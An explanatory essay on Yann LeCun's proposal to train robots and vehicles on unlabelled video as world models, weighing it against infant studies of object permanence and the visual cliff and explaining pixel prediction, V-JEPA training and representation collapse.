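# Learning about objects, physics and danger from unlabelled sensor data, as a way to safer robots and vehicles

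## What is being proposed, and why?

Engineers usually teach robots and self-driving cars with examples that people have labelled by hand, or by letting them practise. Some AI researchers propose starting instead by training the machine on raw video and other sensor recordings until it can predict what happens next in a scene, then using its predictions to avoid accidents. The best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He often uses the example of a car on a cliff road. In *Yann LeCun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from his years at Meta, he points out that a driver beside a cliff can work out, without ever having fallen off one, that turning the wheel towards the edge will send the car over and that "nothing good will come out of this". He says a machine that learns purely by trial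 and error, without a model of the world, would have to go over "thousands of times before you figure out it's a bad idea". It would need thousands more falls to learn how to avoid the edge, and millions more to avoid it in every situation it might meet.

The numbers are rhetorical. LeCun was describing a "tabular" learner, a program that keeps a separate score for every situation and so learns nothing from one cliff about the next. Hardly anyone would put such a program in a car. Learners built on neural networks do apply lessons to similar situations, and their designers can let them crash in a simulator, where a crash uses only computing time. A narrower version of the argument is still useful. A learner without a model has to experience a failure somewhere before it can avoid it, and it can drive off a cliff in a simulator only if someone has put one there.

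### Labels, rewards and prediction

Labelled data are recordings in which a person has marked what is where, for instance by drawing a box around every cyclist. Unlabelled data have no such marks. *Supervised learning* needs labels. The model makes a guess, and a program compares it with the person's label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the next guess closer. In *reinforcement learning*, the machine acts, occasionally receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. In *self-supervised learning*, the answers come from the recording itself. A program hides part of the data (such as the next two seconds of a video), the model predicts the hidden part, and the program measures how far off the prediction was.

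LeCun's case for self-supervised learning rests largely on how much feedback each method gives, which he counts roughly in bits on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A reward is a single number, given only occasionally. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories provides about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). When a system learns by predicting how a video continues, one second of small colour video (30 frames of 256 by 256 pixels) provides about 47 million bits before compression.

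That count overstates how much useful information video contains, because most of the bits describe things no driver needs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of his research plan, gives the example of trees beside a road. A driver has to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the position of each leaf. LeCun therefore wants models to predict a *representation*, the list of numbers into which a model compresses what it senses, rather than pixels. The compression can discard the leaves, though it is hard to train a model to discard the leaves and keep the cyclist. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he compares this with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas while ignoring where each molecule is.

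In the same conversation, LeCun credits automatic emergency braking with a 40 percent cut in frontal collisions in Europe. Those systems use neural networks for image recognition, which engineers have typically trained on labelled pictures. The proposal therefore has to improve on a method that already works, at least for the hazards that people thought to label.

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. LeCun's definition has three parts, which he gives as state, action and next state:

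$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ (in practice, a representation of it), $a_t$ is an action the machine might take, and $f$ is the function the model has to learn. Repeatedly feeding the predicted state back into $f$ with a further action produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted future states. A simpler world model leaves out the action and predicts how the scene will develop by itself. The driver on the cliff road needs a model that includes the action, because the driver has to predict what turning the wheel would do.

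Other people use the term differently. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the company World Labs, calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Some products sold under the name generate explorable scenes for games and need not choose any actions.

### The argument, step by step

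With those terms in place, the reasoning behind the cliff example looks like this:

1. Observation is cheap and safe. A camera can record traffic for years without hurting anyone, and nobody has to label the result.
2. A model that practises predicting those recordings picks up regularities, such as that solid things block each other and that unsupported things fall.
3. With those regularities, the model can predict what would follow from actions the machine has not yet taken.
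4. A machine that can predict the result of an action can reject a harmful one in advance, even if it has never suffered that harm.

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives the motive for the first step. According to Wang's review, one of the paper's main challenges is how machines can learn largely by observation, because interactions in the real world are "expensive and dangerous".

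Three expectations matter most for safety. The first is that hidden objects persist. Step 3 needs this because its predictions start from the machine's estimate of the current scene. If a child walks behind a parked van and drops out of that estimate, no rollout will include her stepping out from behind the van. The second is that different kinds of object behave differently, which makes the predictions in step 3 more accurate. LeCun told Manyika that inanimate objects obey laws that are relatively easy to learn, while things that move by themselves are much harder to predict. A car that treats a pedestrian like a rolling ball will mispredict where she goes next. The third expectation, that some actions are dangerous, serves step 4.

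Step 4 requires more than observation. A perfect world model could predict that the car will end up at the bottom of the cliff without rating that outcome as bad, so something else has to rate it. In LeCun's design this is a separate cost module, which has drawn its own criticism.

There is also a gap between step 2 and step 3. Ordinary traffic video shows cars turning, but it seldom records what the driver did with the wheel, and it never shows what would have happened if she had done something else. LeCun's plan allows for this. Meta AI describes training as mostly passive observation, with some interaction in which the machine acts and observes the result. That seems reasonable, but it means that passive observation, which is cheap and safe, is not enough on its own. The proposal's value depends a good deal on how much the machine still needs to act and how risky those actions are.

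Step 2 was still unproven when LeCun gave the interview. He said nobody had really succeeded in getting a machine to learn to represent the visual world just by watching video, and he called filling in missing parts "our best shot". In 2026 he told Manyika that self-supervised learning was still much harder from video than from text.

### LeCun's design of 2022

The Meta AI preview describes a machine made of six modules. *Perception* estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals. The *world model* fills in what the sensors missed and predicts what may happen next. The *actor* proposes sequences of actions, and the *cost* module rates how bad the predicted states would be. *Short-term memory* stores the current and predicted states with their costs, and a *configurator* sets up the other modules for the task at hand. On the cliff road, the actor might propose a turn towards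 the edge. The world model would predict the fall and the cost would be very high, so the actor would look for a sequence with a lower cost. The machine would carry out only the first action of that sequence and then repeat the cycle, much as engineers already do in model-predictive control. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost. The actor can then improve a plan by small corrections instead of trying plans at random. The preview left a lot open, including how to train the configurator and the part of the cost module that has to be learned.

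### The teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours

LeCun often compares machines with teenagers learning to drive to argue that machines lack this kind of background learning. In Meta AI's version, a teenager who has never driven learns in about 20 hours, while the best autonomous systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of trials in virtual environments, and still drive less reliably than people. Lecture slides by LeCun (2024) contrast "any 17 year-old" with the absence of unlimited "Level-5" driving, the top grade on the industry's scale, at which a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. In October 2026, The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quoted him as saying that a teenager needs only "a few hours of practice".

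A teenager learning to drive already has background knowledge. LeCun agrees with people who raise this objection, and says on the podcast that the question is where the knowledge came from. That is a fair reply, but it changes what we can conclude from the 20 hours of driving practice. Someone who is awake for 15 hours a day has had about 93,000 waking hours by the age of 17, so the practice adds roughly 0.02 percent. As Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun argued in July 2026 that simply looking around teaches a child more about how the world works than the whole written internet teaches the largest chatbot. On that view, the teenager already has a huge amount of data and needs very little more to learn a new task.

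The comparison supports the idea that earlier learning carries over to driving, but it is much weaker evidence that the earlier learning came from watching. A 17-year-old has also walked into things, fallen off a bicycle, crossed roads and listened to years of warnings from adults. Even the infants LeCun described to Manyika experiment, by throwing their toys from their high chairs over and over to see them fall.

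A learner driver also usually has an adult in the passenger seat who points out hazards, corrects mistakes and can shout, or brake, before a mistake becomes a crash. In machine-learning terms, the teenager gets labels and rewards from a teacher, and some protection while exploring, so 20 hours of supervised driving teaches a good deal more than 20 hours alone.

The most important omission here is how well the teenager drives afterwards. New drivers crash more often per mile than experienced ones, which is why insurers charge them more and many places restrict when they may drive or whom they may carry. Passing a test after 20 hours is a low standard compared with Level 5, which is about the highest anyone has set for a machine. By definition, a driverless taxi that works well only within one city does not meet Level 5.

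The crash record also gives a reason to doubt the proposal, one that LeCun's comparison obscures. New drivers already have all the knowledge the proposal would give a machine. They expect hidden people to still be there, can tell a pedestrian from a parked car, and know that cliffs are dangerous, yet they crash more often than experienced drivers. Some of the extra crashes come from youthful risk-taking, which would not carry over to a machine, but some probably come from inexperience with how dangerous situations develop on the road. A car with general knowledge of objects might avoid driving off a cliff on its first day and still be a mediocre driver.

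### Who is pursuing it in 2026

LeCun left Meta after 12 years, confirming his exit in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would not invest in his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, but that the two planned a partnership. LeCun is executive chairman of the company, which is based in Paris. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* also lists Toyota's investment arm, Toyota Ventures.

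On its website, AMI Labs promises world models that let a system predict the consequences of its actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails", but it does not describe the guardrails. The uses it names include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare, but not cars. LeCun linked prediction to safety more directly in Seoul in October, arguing in remarks printed by The Korea Times that nobody can make sure a system will act safely if it cannot predict what its actions will do. He was claiming that prediction is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient.

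The timetable is vague. Financial Express quotes Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, as saying that the project "starts with fundamental research" and is not the sort of start-up that has a product in three months. LeCun said in March that the first models would come quickly and go to partners such as Toyota and Samsung, with a "universal world model" as the eventual aim, according to *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, an interview that Wired first published. Six months later Michael Rabbat, who leads the company's work on world models, described a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

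Runway, a company known for generating video, is trying a similar approach. On 30 September 2026 it presented Praxis-1, a model for controlling robots. In *Runway*, an essay written with a newsletter that Runway sponsors, its co-chief executive Germanidis says that robot data are scarce while video is practically unlimited. The company therefore trains the model on video first, and robot developers then train it further on data from their own robots to fill the gap between watching and acting.

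Nvidia has its own family of open world models, called Cosmos (Tom's Hardware, *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*). World Labs, which the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy that September, builds interactive three-dimensional environments from text, images and video. Sriram and Basil, in *AMD acquires World Labs in $8.2 billion deal*, list robotics and simulation among the possible uses. The trial-and-error learner from LeCun's example could also train in such an environment, where it could go over the cliff repeatedly without physical harm.

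## How do infants come to know about objects and danger?

LeCun's argument relies on infants, who seem to learn how objects behave before they can do much except look. Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists infer what they expect from how long they look at things. Studies using this method have reported many early abilities, but researchers have long disputed whether infants really have them. Psychologists test what infants know about danger by putting them at the edge of a drop, and those results fit the proposal less well.

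### The rotating screen

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists followed Jean Piaget, who held that infants acquire *object permanence* at about nine months. Object permanence is the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight. His evidence was that younger infants who watch someone cover a toy with a cloth will not lift the cloth to get it. Critics replied that these infants might know where the toy is but be unable to combine lifting the cloth with grasping the toy. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, therefore designed a test that required infants only to look.

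The researchers sat 21 infants, averaging five months and 12 days old, in front of a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a small stage. The screen swung through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, and then back. They repeated this until the infants had *habituated*, meaning their looking time had dropped by at least half. Next they put a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached it, after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished, then swung back to reveal the box still in place. A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch unnoticed to an identical stage with no box. Two observers who could not see the stage timed how long each infant looked.

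The impossible event repeated the full swing that the infants had already tired of. Infants who had forgotten the box should have preferred the shorter swing, which was new to them. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials (p = 0.0004). Another 22 infants saw the same movements with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it, and showed no overall preference. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box is still there and that one solid thing cannot pass through another.

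Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger infants. At four and a half months, 12 infants looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and at the possible one for 17.7. Another 12, who saw the same two swings without the box, looked for an average of 15.1 and 16.2 seconds, respectively. The groups were small, and individual infants varied a great deal.

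Psychologists call this a *violation-of-expectation test*. It compares the reaction to a possible event with the reaction to a matched impossible one. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, review nearly 40 years of such tests, including these:

| Age in months | Event that infants looked at for longer |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | An object rolls through an obstacle behind a screen |
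| 3.5 | A screen swings through the space where a hidden box stands |
| 4.5 | A box stays in mid-air after a hand lets go of it |
| 5.5 | A tall toy rabbit passes behind a screen without showing in its high window |
| 7.5 | A dotted ball goes behind a narrow screen and a striped one comes out |
| 11.5 | A green ball goes behind a narrow screen and a red one comes out |

Expectations about gravity and support also become more precise with age. At four and a half months, infants expect a box to fall if nothing is under it. Baillargeon, Needham and DeVos reported in 1992 that infants don't take into account how much of the box rests on a platform until about six and a half months. Object permanence seems to develop just as gradually. When an object is hidden behind a screen, an infant may expect something to be there months before she expects it to be the same colour.

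### What a longer look can prove

Marshall Haith and Elizabeth Spelke debated these findings at a conference in Washington in 1997. Haith (1998), in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, objected that his colleagues' interpretations of infant behaviour were "much too rich". According to Margoni and colleagues, he thought infants might feel only a vague unease at odd events, and that ruling out one or two simple explanations helped little when dozens remained. Spelke (1998) argued that psychologists finally had the tools to study the minds of children too young to speak.

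Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered a simple explanation for the rotating screen results. Infants often prefer a familiar sight until they have finished taking it in, and then turn to new ones. An infant who was still taking in the screen's full swing might look longer at the impossible event because it repeated that swing, without thinking about the box. The researchers habituated 36 infants to one of three events, including the impossible one, and then tested them on the same set of events. They concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity accounted for the looking times.

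Baillargeon's 1987 results give some reason to doubt the familiarity explanation. If infants looked longer at the full swing because they had not finished with it, they should also have preferred it when there was no box, and they did not. The youngest group, aged about three and a half months, provides stronger evidence. Only the nine who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event (23.8 seconds against 14.7). The 11 who habituated slowly should have shown the strongest preference for the full swing if the familiarity explanation were right, but they looked at it slightly less (23.5 seconds against 27.7). Baillargeon divided the infants this way only after examining their looking times, which would be a serious weakness if she had not found the same pattern in 24 more infants.

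Other experiments avoid the problem by skipping habituation. The infants who saw a box stay in mid-air had no earlier trials that could have made one event more familiar than the other. When the experimenter's hand kept hold of the box, so that nothing impossible happened, the preference disappeared. That result is hard to explain unless infants have some expectation that unsupported things fall. It leaves open whether they understand gravity, but that may not matter much for a robot, which needs an expectation that also holds for objects it has never seen.

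Psychologists still disagree about the method. Paulus (2022) argued that they should abandon it, and Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defended it in a reply. Margoni and colleagues answer that Paulus confuses the method with particular interpretations of its results. Their review openly favours explanations in terms of expectations, and Baillargeon, who co-wrote the review, is not a neutral judge because she helped to invent the method. The review also accepts some important limits. The test gives only a yes-or-no result, so a looking-time difference twice as large does not mean that the infant was twice as surprised. Many of the abilities appear only when experimenters set up the test to help the infant.

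The best check on whether the effect is just noise from small samples is *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024). Kunin and colleagues pooled 76 published and unpublished studies of 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months, following a plan they had registered in advance. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds, or 25 percent, longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how widely looking times vary), and it fell to between 0.17 and 0.23 after correcting for the chance that disappointing results went unpublished. Infants who habituated faster looked longer at new sights but did not look longer at unexpected ones, which counts against the idea that the two reactions are the same.

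So the effect is probably real, and it is small. The analysis is not a large replication of the rotating screen, though. It combines existing experiments, does not include either of the screen studies, and draws mostly on tests about people and other agents. (Kunin and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between those tests and the ones about objects.)

Piaget's observation holds even if the generous interpretation is right. At four months, infants look longer when a hidden box seems to vanish, but they do not search under the cloth until eight or nine months. Margoni and colleagues explain the delay by limited mental resources. A young infant can keep a hidden object in mind, or can pull away one thing to reach another, but cannot do both together. A machine could have the same gap for different reasons, since detecting that a pedestrian has unexpectedly vanished does not by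 itself make a vehicle brake.

### At the edge of a drop

In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described the *visual cliff*, a glass-topped table with a board across the middle. On one side a checked pattern lay directly beneath the glass. On the other it lay about a metre below, so that side looked like a drop. Mothers called to their infants, aged 6 to 14 months, from each side in turn. Of the 36 infants, 27 left the board. All 27 crawled onto the shallow side at least once, but only three crawled onto the deep side. Chicks less than a day old also avoided the deep side.

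Unlike a day-old chick, a human infant who can crawl has had at least half a year to learn about falling, so the experiment could not show where her caution came from. Joseph Campos and colleagues lowered infants too young to crawl onto the glass and measured their heart rates. At about two months, infants' hearts slowed over the deep side, which usually goes with interest, whereas fear would have speeded them up. In studies that Campos, Bertenthal and Kermoian published in 1992, infants' hearts speeded up once they had experience of moving about on their own. Infants who could not yet crawl but had practised in wheeled walkers reacted in the same way. Among crawlers, avoidance increased with the number of weeks they had been crawling, whatever age they had started.

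The two-month-olds could evidently see a difference between the two sides, but they did not treat the deep side as bad. LeCun makes the same separation between his world model and his cost module. Infants seem to need months of moving around to connect seeing the deep side with treating it as bad.

Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, replaced the glass with real slopes, gaps and drops, and had an experimenter stay close enough to catch the infants. In a study published in 1997, she followed infants from their first weeks of crawling until after they could walk. New crawlers plunged down slopes that were far too steep for them. Over weeks of practice, they learned to judge which slopes they could manage, and refused the others or found another way down. When they began to walk, they again went over the edge of slopes that were far too steep.

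Her work on gaps, published in 2000, showed a similar pattern within a single age group. Infants of about nine months, who had more experience sitting than crawling, avoided leaning too far over a gap when sitting but fell into risky gaps when crawling. In 2013, she and Kari Kretch tested 12-month-olds at an adjustable drop-off. The 16 experienced crawlers refused to go over risky drops, while the 17 new walkers repeatedly stepped off the edge. Adolph thinks infants learn what their bodies can do in a particular posture, rather than a general fear of heights, and have to learn it again when their posture changes.

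Other researchers disagree about how complete the reset is. David Witherington, Campos and colleagues reported in 2005 that new walkers avoided the deep side of the visual cliff more consistently than crawlers of the same age. The glass over the visual cliff may explain some of the conflict, because it gives infants a solid surface to feel under their hands or feet, which Adolph's drops lack.

Infants also get a lot of practice. Adolph and colleagues reported in 2012 that toddlers aged 12 to 19 months took an average of 2,368 steps and fell 17 times per hour of free play. At six active hours a day, they would fall about 100 times a day and 3,000 times a month. The driver in LeCun's cliff example has probably fallen thousands of times too, from much lower heights.

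In a study published in 2021, Danyang Han and Adolph examined 563 falls by 138 infants and found that the infants fussed after only 4 percent of them and were usually playing again within seconds. Falling did not make them avoid walking or the objects they had fallen over. Han and Adolph contrasted this with reinforcement learning, which relies on bad outcomes to discourage the learner. The infants seem to learn caution mainly by moving about a great deal and making frequent, mostly harmless mistakes, rather than by being hurt.

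These findings support one half of LeCun's claim, that an agent can become cautious about an accident it has never had. Crawling infants avoid a metre-high drop without having fallen a metre. An agent can also learn from someone else's reaction. In an experiment that Sorce and colleagues published in 1985, most one-year-olds crossed a shallow visual cliff if their mothers smiled at them from the far side, but none did if their mothers looked afraid.

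The other half, that watching is the main way to learn about danger, looks weak as a claim about infants. They watch the world for months but become wary of drops only after they start to move. A car also cannot crash harmlessly 17 times an hour, as a toddler can fall, except in simulation or at walking pace on a closed track. And if Adolph is right, a model of danger learned from one vehicle's recordings may be wrong for another. A gap in traffic that suits an empty van may be too short for the same van fully loaded. A machine does have one advantage over a toddler here, since its engineers can measure its weight and stopping distance and give it the numbers.

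### Built in or learned?

In 1987, Baillargeon set out two explanations for how infants could have object permanence so early. One was Spelke's, that infants are born with a conception of objects as bounded things that exist continuously and move along continuous paths. Psychologists call such inborn ideas *core knowledge*. The other was that infants are born only with a way of learning that lets them work out permanence from a limited number of observations. Baillargeon said her experiments could not show which was right.

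The early ages favour Spelke's view somewhat, because they leave little time for learning. Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, add that researchers can sometimes observe core knowledge in newborns. But infants have had a fair amount of experience by two and a half months, and the later changes in the table look like learning. Many accounts now combine innate knowledge with learning. Baillargeon and colleagues think infants start with a few principles, such as persistence and gravity, and then learn which details matter for each kind of event. Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that infants inherit less, a "kickstart" that directs their attention to the right things, and that the rest develops gradually.

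If Spelke is right, infants are poor evidence that watching is enough to learn object permanence, since they never had to learn it that way. A machine that starts with random weights would have to learn from video what evolution gave the infant. It might still succeed, because an ability that is inborn in one species may also be learnable from data. But how quickly infants show the ability would not indicate how hard it is to learn, and engineers might do better to build the knowledge in.

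If infants learn about objects from experience, the prospects for machines learning the same way are better. An infant of three and a half months who has been awake for nine hours a day has had about 950 hours of experience, and a suitable learner should need no more than that. If a model still failed after watching far more ordinary video, the problem would probably be how it learns or what the video shows. Researchers have trained models on video from cameras worn on infants' heads partly to test this.

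Even at that age, infants do more than watch. Baillargeon pointed out that they wave their arms and bring things in front of their eyes, so they could notice their hands hiding objects and objects hiding their hands. Handling things also helps later on. Margoni and colleagues describe experiments in which infants handled two balls before seeing one apparently turn into the other. These infants noticed a change from green to red at ten and a half months, a month earlier than usual. They noticed a change from dots to stripes at six and a half months, or at five and a half if someone supported them while they held the balls. If infants rely that much on touch and action, a machine that only watches should learn that hidden things persist well before it learns which of their features persist, and it may need much more visual data than an infant to learn the latter.

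## How can a machine learn about objects from data nobody has labelled?

Researchers have mostly trained self-supervised video models to predict hidden pixels, a representation of the hidden part of the video, or the state of each object in the scene. Any of these can teach a model something about how objects look and move, but they differ in how much the model's predictions improve when it keeps track of something it cannot see. A car needs to do this when a child walks behind a van.

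### Predicting pixels

The simplest version is to show the model a few frames of video and have it predict the next ones, pixel by pixel. LeCun worked on this before he came to prefer predicting representations. In *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015), Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun trained networks this way and explained why the predicted frames were blurred.

Imagine a ball that rolls behind a screen and comes out on the left or the right with equal chance. Take one pixel on the left, at a spot the ball would cover if it came out there. Its value will be 1 if the ball appears and 0 if it doesn't. If the model predicts a value $p$, its average squared error is

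$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2$$

This average error is lowest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals ¼. Predicting 1 or 0 gives an average error of ½, twice as much. The same calculation applies on the right, so the best prediction is a half-bright ball on each side of the screen, which never occurs in any recording. The further ahead the model predicts, the more possible futures it averages together and the blurrier its prediction becomes.

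Using the absolute error instead of the squared error helps a little, because the best prediction is then the median of the possible values rather than the mean. If the ball came out on the left 60 percent of the time, the model would predict a full ball on the left and nothing on the right. The picture would be sharp, but it would leave out the outcome that happens the other 40 percent of the time.

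A network trained on squared error can predict video much less accurately than a method that just repeats the last frame. Mathieu and his co-authors tested their networks on 378 videos of people in action and scored only the moving parts of the picture. For predictions two frames ahead, the network trained on squared error scored 22.5 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy, where higher is better, while repeating the last frame scored 26.3.

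The error measure causes this averaging, though, and engineers can avoid it while still predicting pixels. Mathieu and colleagues added a second network that learned to tell predicted sequences from real ones. A half-bright ball is easy to detect as a fake, so the predictor has to place the ball on one side or the other. Today's video generators start from random noise and produce sharp frames of one possible future at a time.

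A model trained to predict pixels gains little from keeping track of a hidden ball. While the ball is behind a screen, a model that has lost track of it can still predict every pixel of the screen correctly. Tracking the ball improves predictions only when it comes out, and only if the model's input reaches back to when it went in. Mathieu's networks took four frames as input, which is well under a second of ordinary video. The improvement is also small, because a ball 20 pixels across covers about 0.5 percent of a 256-by-256 frame. A model can get a low average error by predicting walls and floors well.

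### Predicting representations

V-JEPA, short for video joint-embedding predictive architecture, is Meta's best-known attempt to train a model on LeCun's principle of predicting representations. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, describe the training, which works like this:

1. A program takes a clip of 16 frames, covering about three seconds, and cuts it into small patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels and spans two frames, so a clip of 224 by 224 pixels gives 1,568 of them. The program then hides about 90 percent of the patches.
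2. The *encoder* turns the visible patches into representations, one list of numbers for each patch.
3. The *predictor* takes these lists, along with markers that show where the hidden patches were, and predicts a representation for each hidden patch.
4. A second copy of the encoder, the *target encoder*, processes the whole clip with nothing hidden. Its representations of the hidden patches serve as the correct answers.
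5. The program measures the difference between predictions and answers, and adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce it. It then moves the target encoder's internal numbers a small step towards the encoder's.

In symbols, training looks for the encoder settings $\theta$ and predictor settings $\phi$ that minimise

$$\lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(x), \Delta_y) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

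Here $x$ is the visible part of the clip, $y$ is the hidden part and $\Delta_y$ says where the hidden part was. $E$ and $P$ are the encoder and predictor, and the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The letters sg stand for *stop-gradient*, which means that the program treats the answers as fixed when it works out its adjustments. The bar over $\theta$ marks the target encoder, whose settings follow a running average:

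$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta$$

with $m$ just below 1.

Bardes and colleagues trained V-JEPA on about 2 million public videos. *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024) compares two versions of it, with 300 million and 600 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to other video models. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained its successor on 22 million videos and images, including over 1 million hours of video, using encoders of up to about 1 billion parameters. Training for a later version, V-JEPA 2.1, also scores predictions at the visible positions, and *Human-JEPA* (2026) attributes that version's more detailed features to this change.

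These models train on far more hours of video than a young infant has spent awake. In a standard run, the original V-JEPA processed 90,000 batches of 3,072 clips, or about 230,000 hours of video counting repeats. An infant of three and a half months has been awake for roughly 950 hours. But Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, found that a model trained on only 128 hours of unique video still did better than chance on a test of intuitive physics. So the infant's 950 hours may well contain enough information for a machine, even if current training methods have to go over it many times.

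### Why the encoder does not cheat

The model could reach zero error in this training without learning anything about the videos. If the encoder gave the same list of numbers for every patch of every video, the predictor would only have to learn to output that list. Researchers call this *collapse*.

V-JEPA uses a stop-gradient and a slow target encoder to make collapse unlikely. The stop-gradient lets the program reduce the error only by changing its predictions, not by making the answers easier. The target encoder does change, but it lags behind the encoder being trained. Collapse is still possible, because the error would be zero if both encoders always gave the same constant list.

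Bardes and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why this works. When training minimises absolute error, the best possible predictor outputs the median of all the answers that fit the information it gets from the encoder. The remaining error comes from the spread of those answers around the median. The encoder can reduce that spread only by passing on more information about the clip, which pushes it away from giving the same output for every clip. The argument assumes that the predictor stays close to its best throughout training, and the researchers hypothesise that the slow target encoder makes this possible.

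Not everyone is satisfied with that. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, object that theoretical understanding of these devices remains limited, since together they do not generally minimise any well-defined quantity. Their model uses neither. It adds a penalty to the prediction error instead:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

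To calculate the penalty, the program projects a batch of representations onto 1,024 random directions and checks how closely the values along each direction follow a bell curve. If the representation is constant, all the values along a direction fall at one point instead of forming a bell curve, so collapse increases the loss. The number $\lambda$, set to 0.1, controls how much the penalty counts. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor, though its tasks are simple, such as pushing a block to a target.

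A model can also avoid complete collapse and still lose important information. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) addresses representations that selectively lose information about what makes a scene change. A driving model might represent each street differently but leave out a ball rolling across it. Engineers may not notice this from the training loss. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of video models for robot-assisted surgery, points out that the loss can fall without the representations becoming more useful, so researchers need separate tests of what the representations contain.

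### What the encoder leaves out

Assran and colleagues say V-JEPA 2 has an advantage over models that predict pixels because it can ignore details such as leaves. Its encoder can drop these details because the loss doesn't reward keeping anything that doesn't help predict something else. The encoder has enough room to keep them, since the 1-billion-parameter version uses 1,408 numbers for each patch, nearly as many as the 1,536 colour values in the patch itself.

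The loss does not take into account how much a detail matters to a driver. A cyclist's glance over her shoulder is worth representing if the clip is long enough to show her turning afterwards, because it helps predict the turn. If the clip ends before the turn, the glance does little to help prediction and the encoder may drop it, in which case the car cannot use it as a warning.

Predicting representations does not fully solve the averaging problem either. If the ball can come out on either side of the screen, the encoder might record that a ball will appear but not where. The prediction would then be correct but wouldn't help in deciding which way to steer. If the encoder does record the side, the predictor still has to give a single prediction when two outcomes are possible. *VJEPA* (2026), a similarly named variant, has the model predict a probability distribution over future representations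 instead. That seems better suited to a machine that must also allow for the less likely side.

Bardes and colleagues compared the two kinds of target directly, using the same network, videos and masks. With the trained encoder left unchanged, the version that predicted representations recognised 73.7 percent of the actions in Kinetics-400, a video collection where the objects in view often reveal the action. The version that predicted pixels recognised 68.6 percent. On Something-Something v2, where the model has to recognise the movement itself, the scores were almost the same (66.2 and 66.0 percent). This comparison is therefore little evidence that predicting representations teaches a model more about motion. Garrido and colleagues report a clear advantage for V-JEPA on tests of intuitive physics, but the pixel model they used was trained on different data.

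### When a mask rewards memory

Training a model to fill in hidden parts of a video does not necessarily teach it to retain information from earlier frames. If the program hides one small patch in the middle of a car door, the model can fill it in from the surrounding paint, without using earlier frames or even recognising the car.

V-JEPA's training task hides large blocks of the video and keeps each block in the same place for the whole clip. This makes the task harder because the model cannot copy the answer from the previous frame. If a ball rolls into a hidden block and out the other side, the model has to infer where it was in between. The block hides the ball as a screen would, but the target encoder receives the full clip, so the model gets a correct answer for every moment the ball was out of sight.

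When a real screen hides a ball, the camera films only the screen, so the recording doesn't show where the ball is. Training still rewards the model for remembering the ball if the ball reappears within the clip, at a place the program has hidden from the model. But it doesn't directly reward the model for representing the ball while it is behind the screen. The target encoder sees the ball before and after, so its representation of the screen could include the ball, but the loss doesn't require this.

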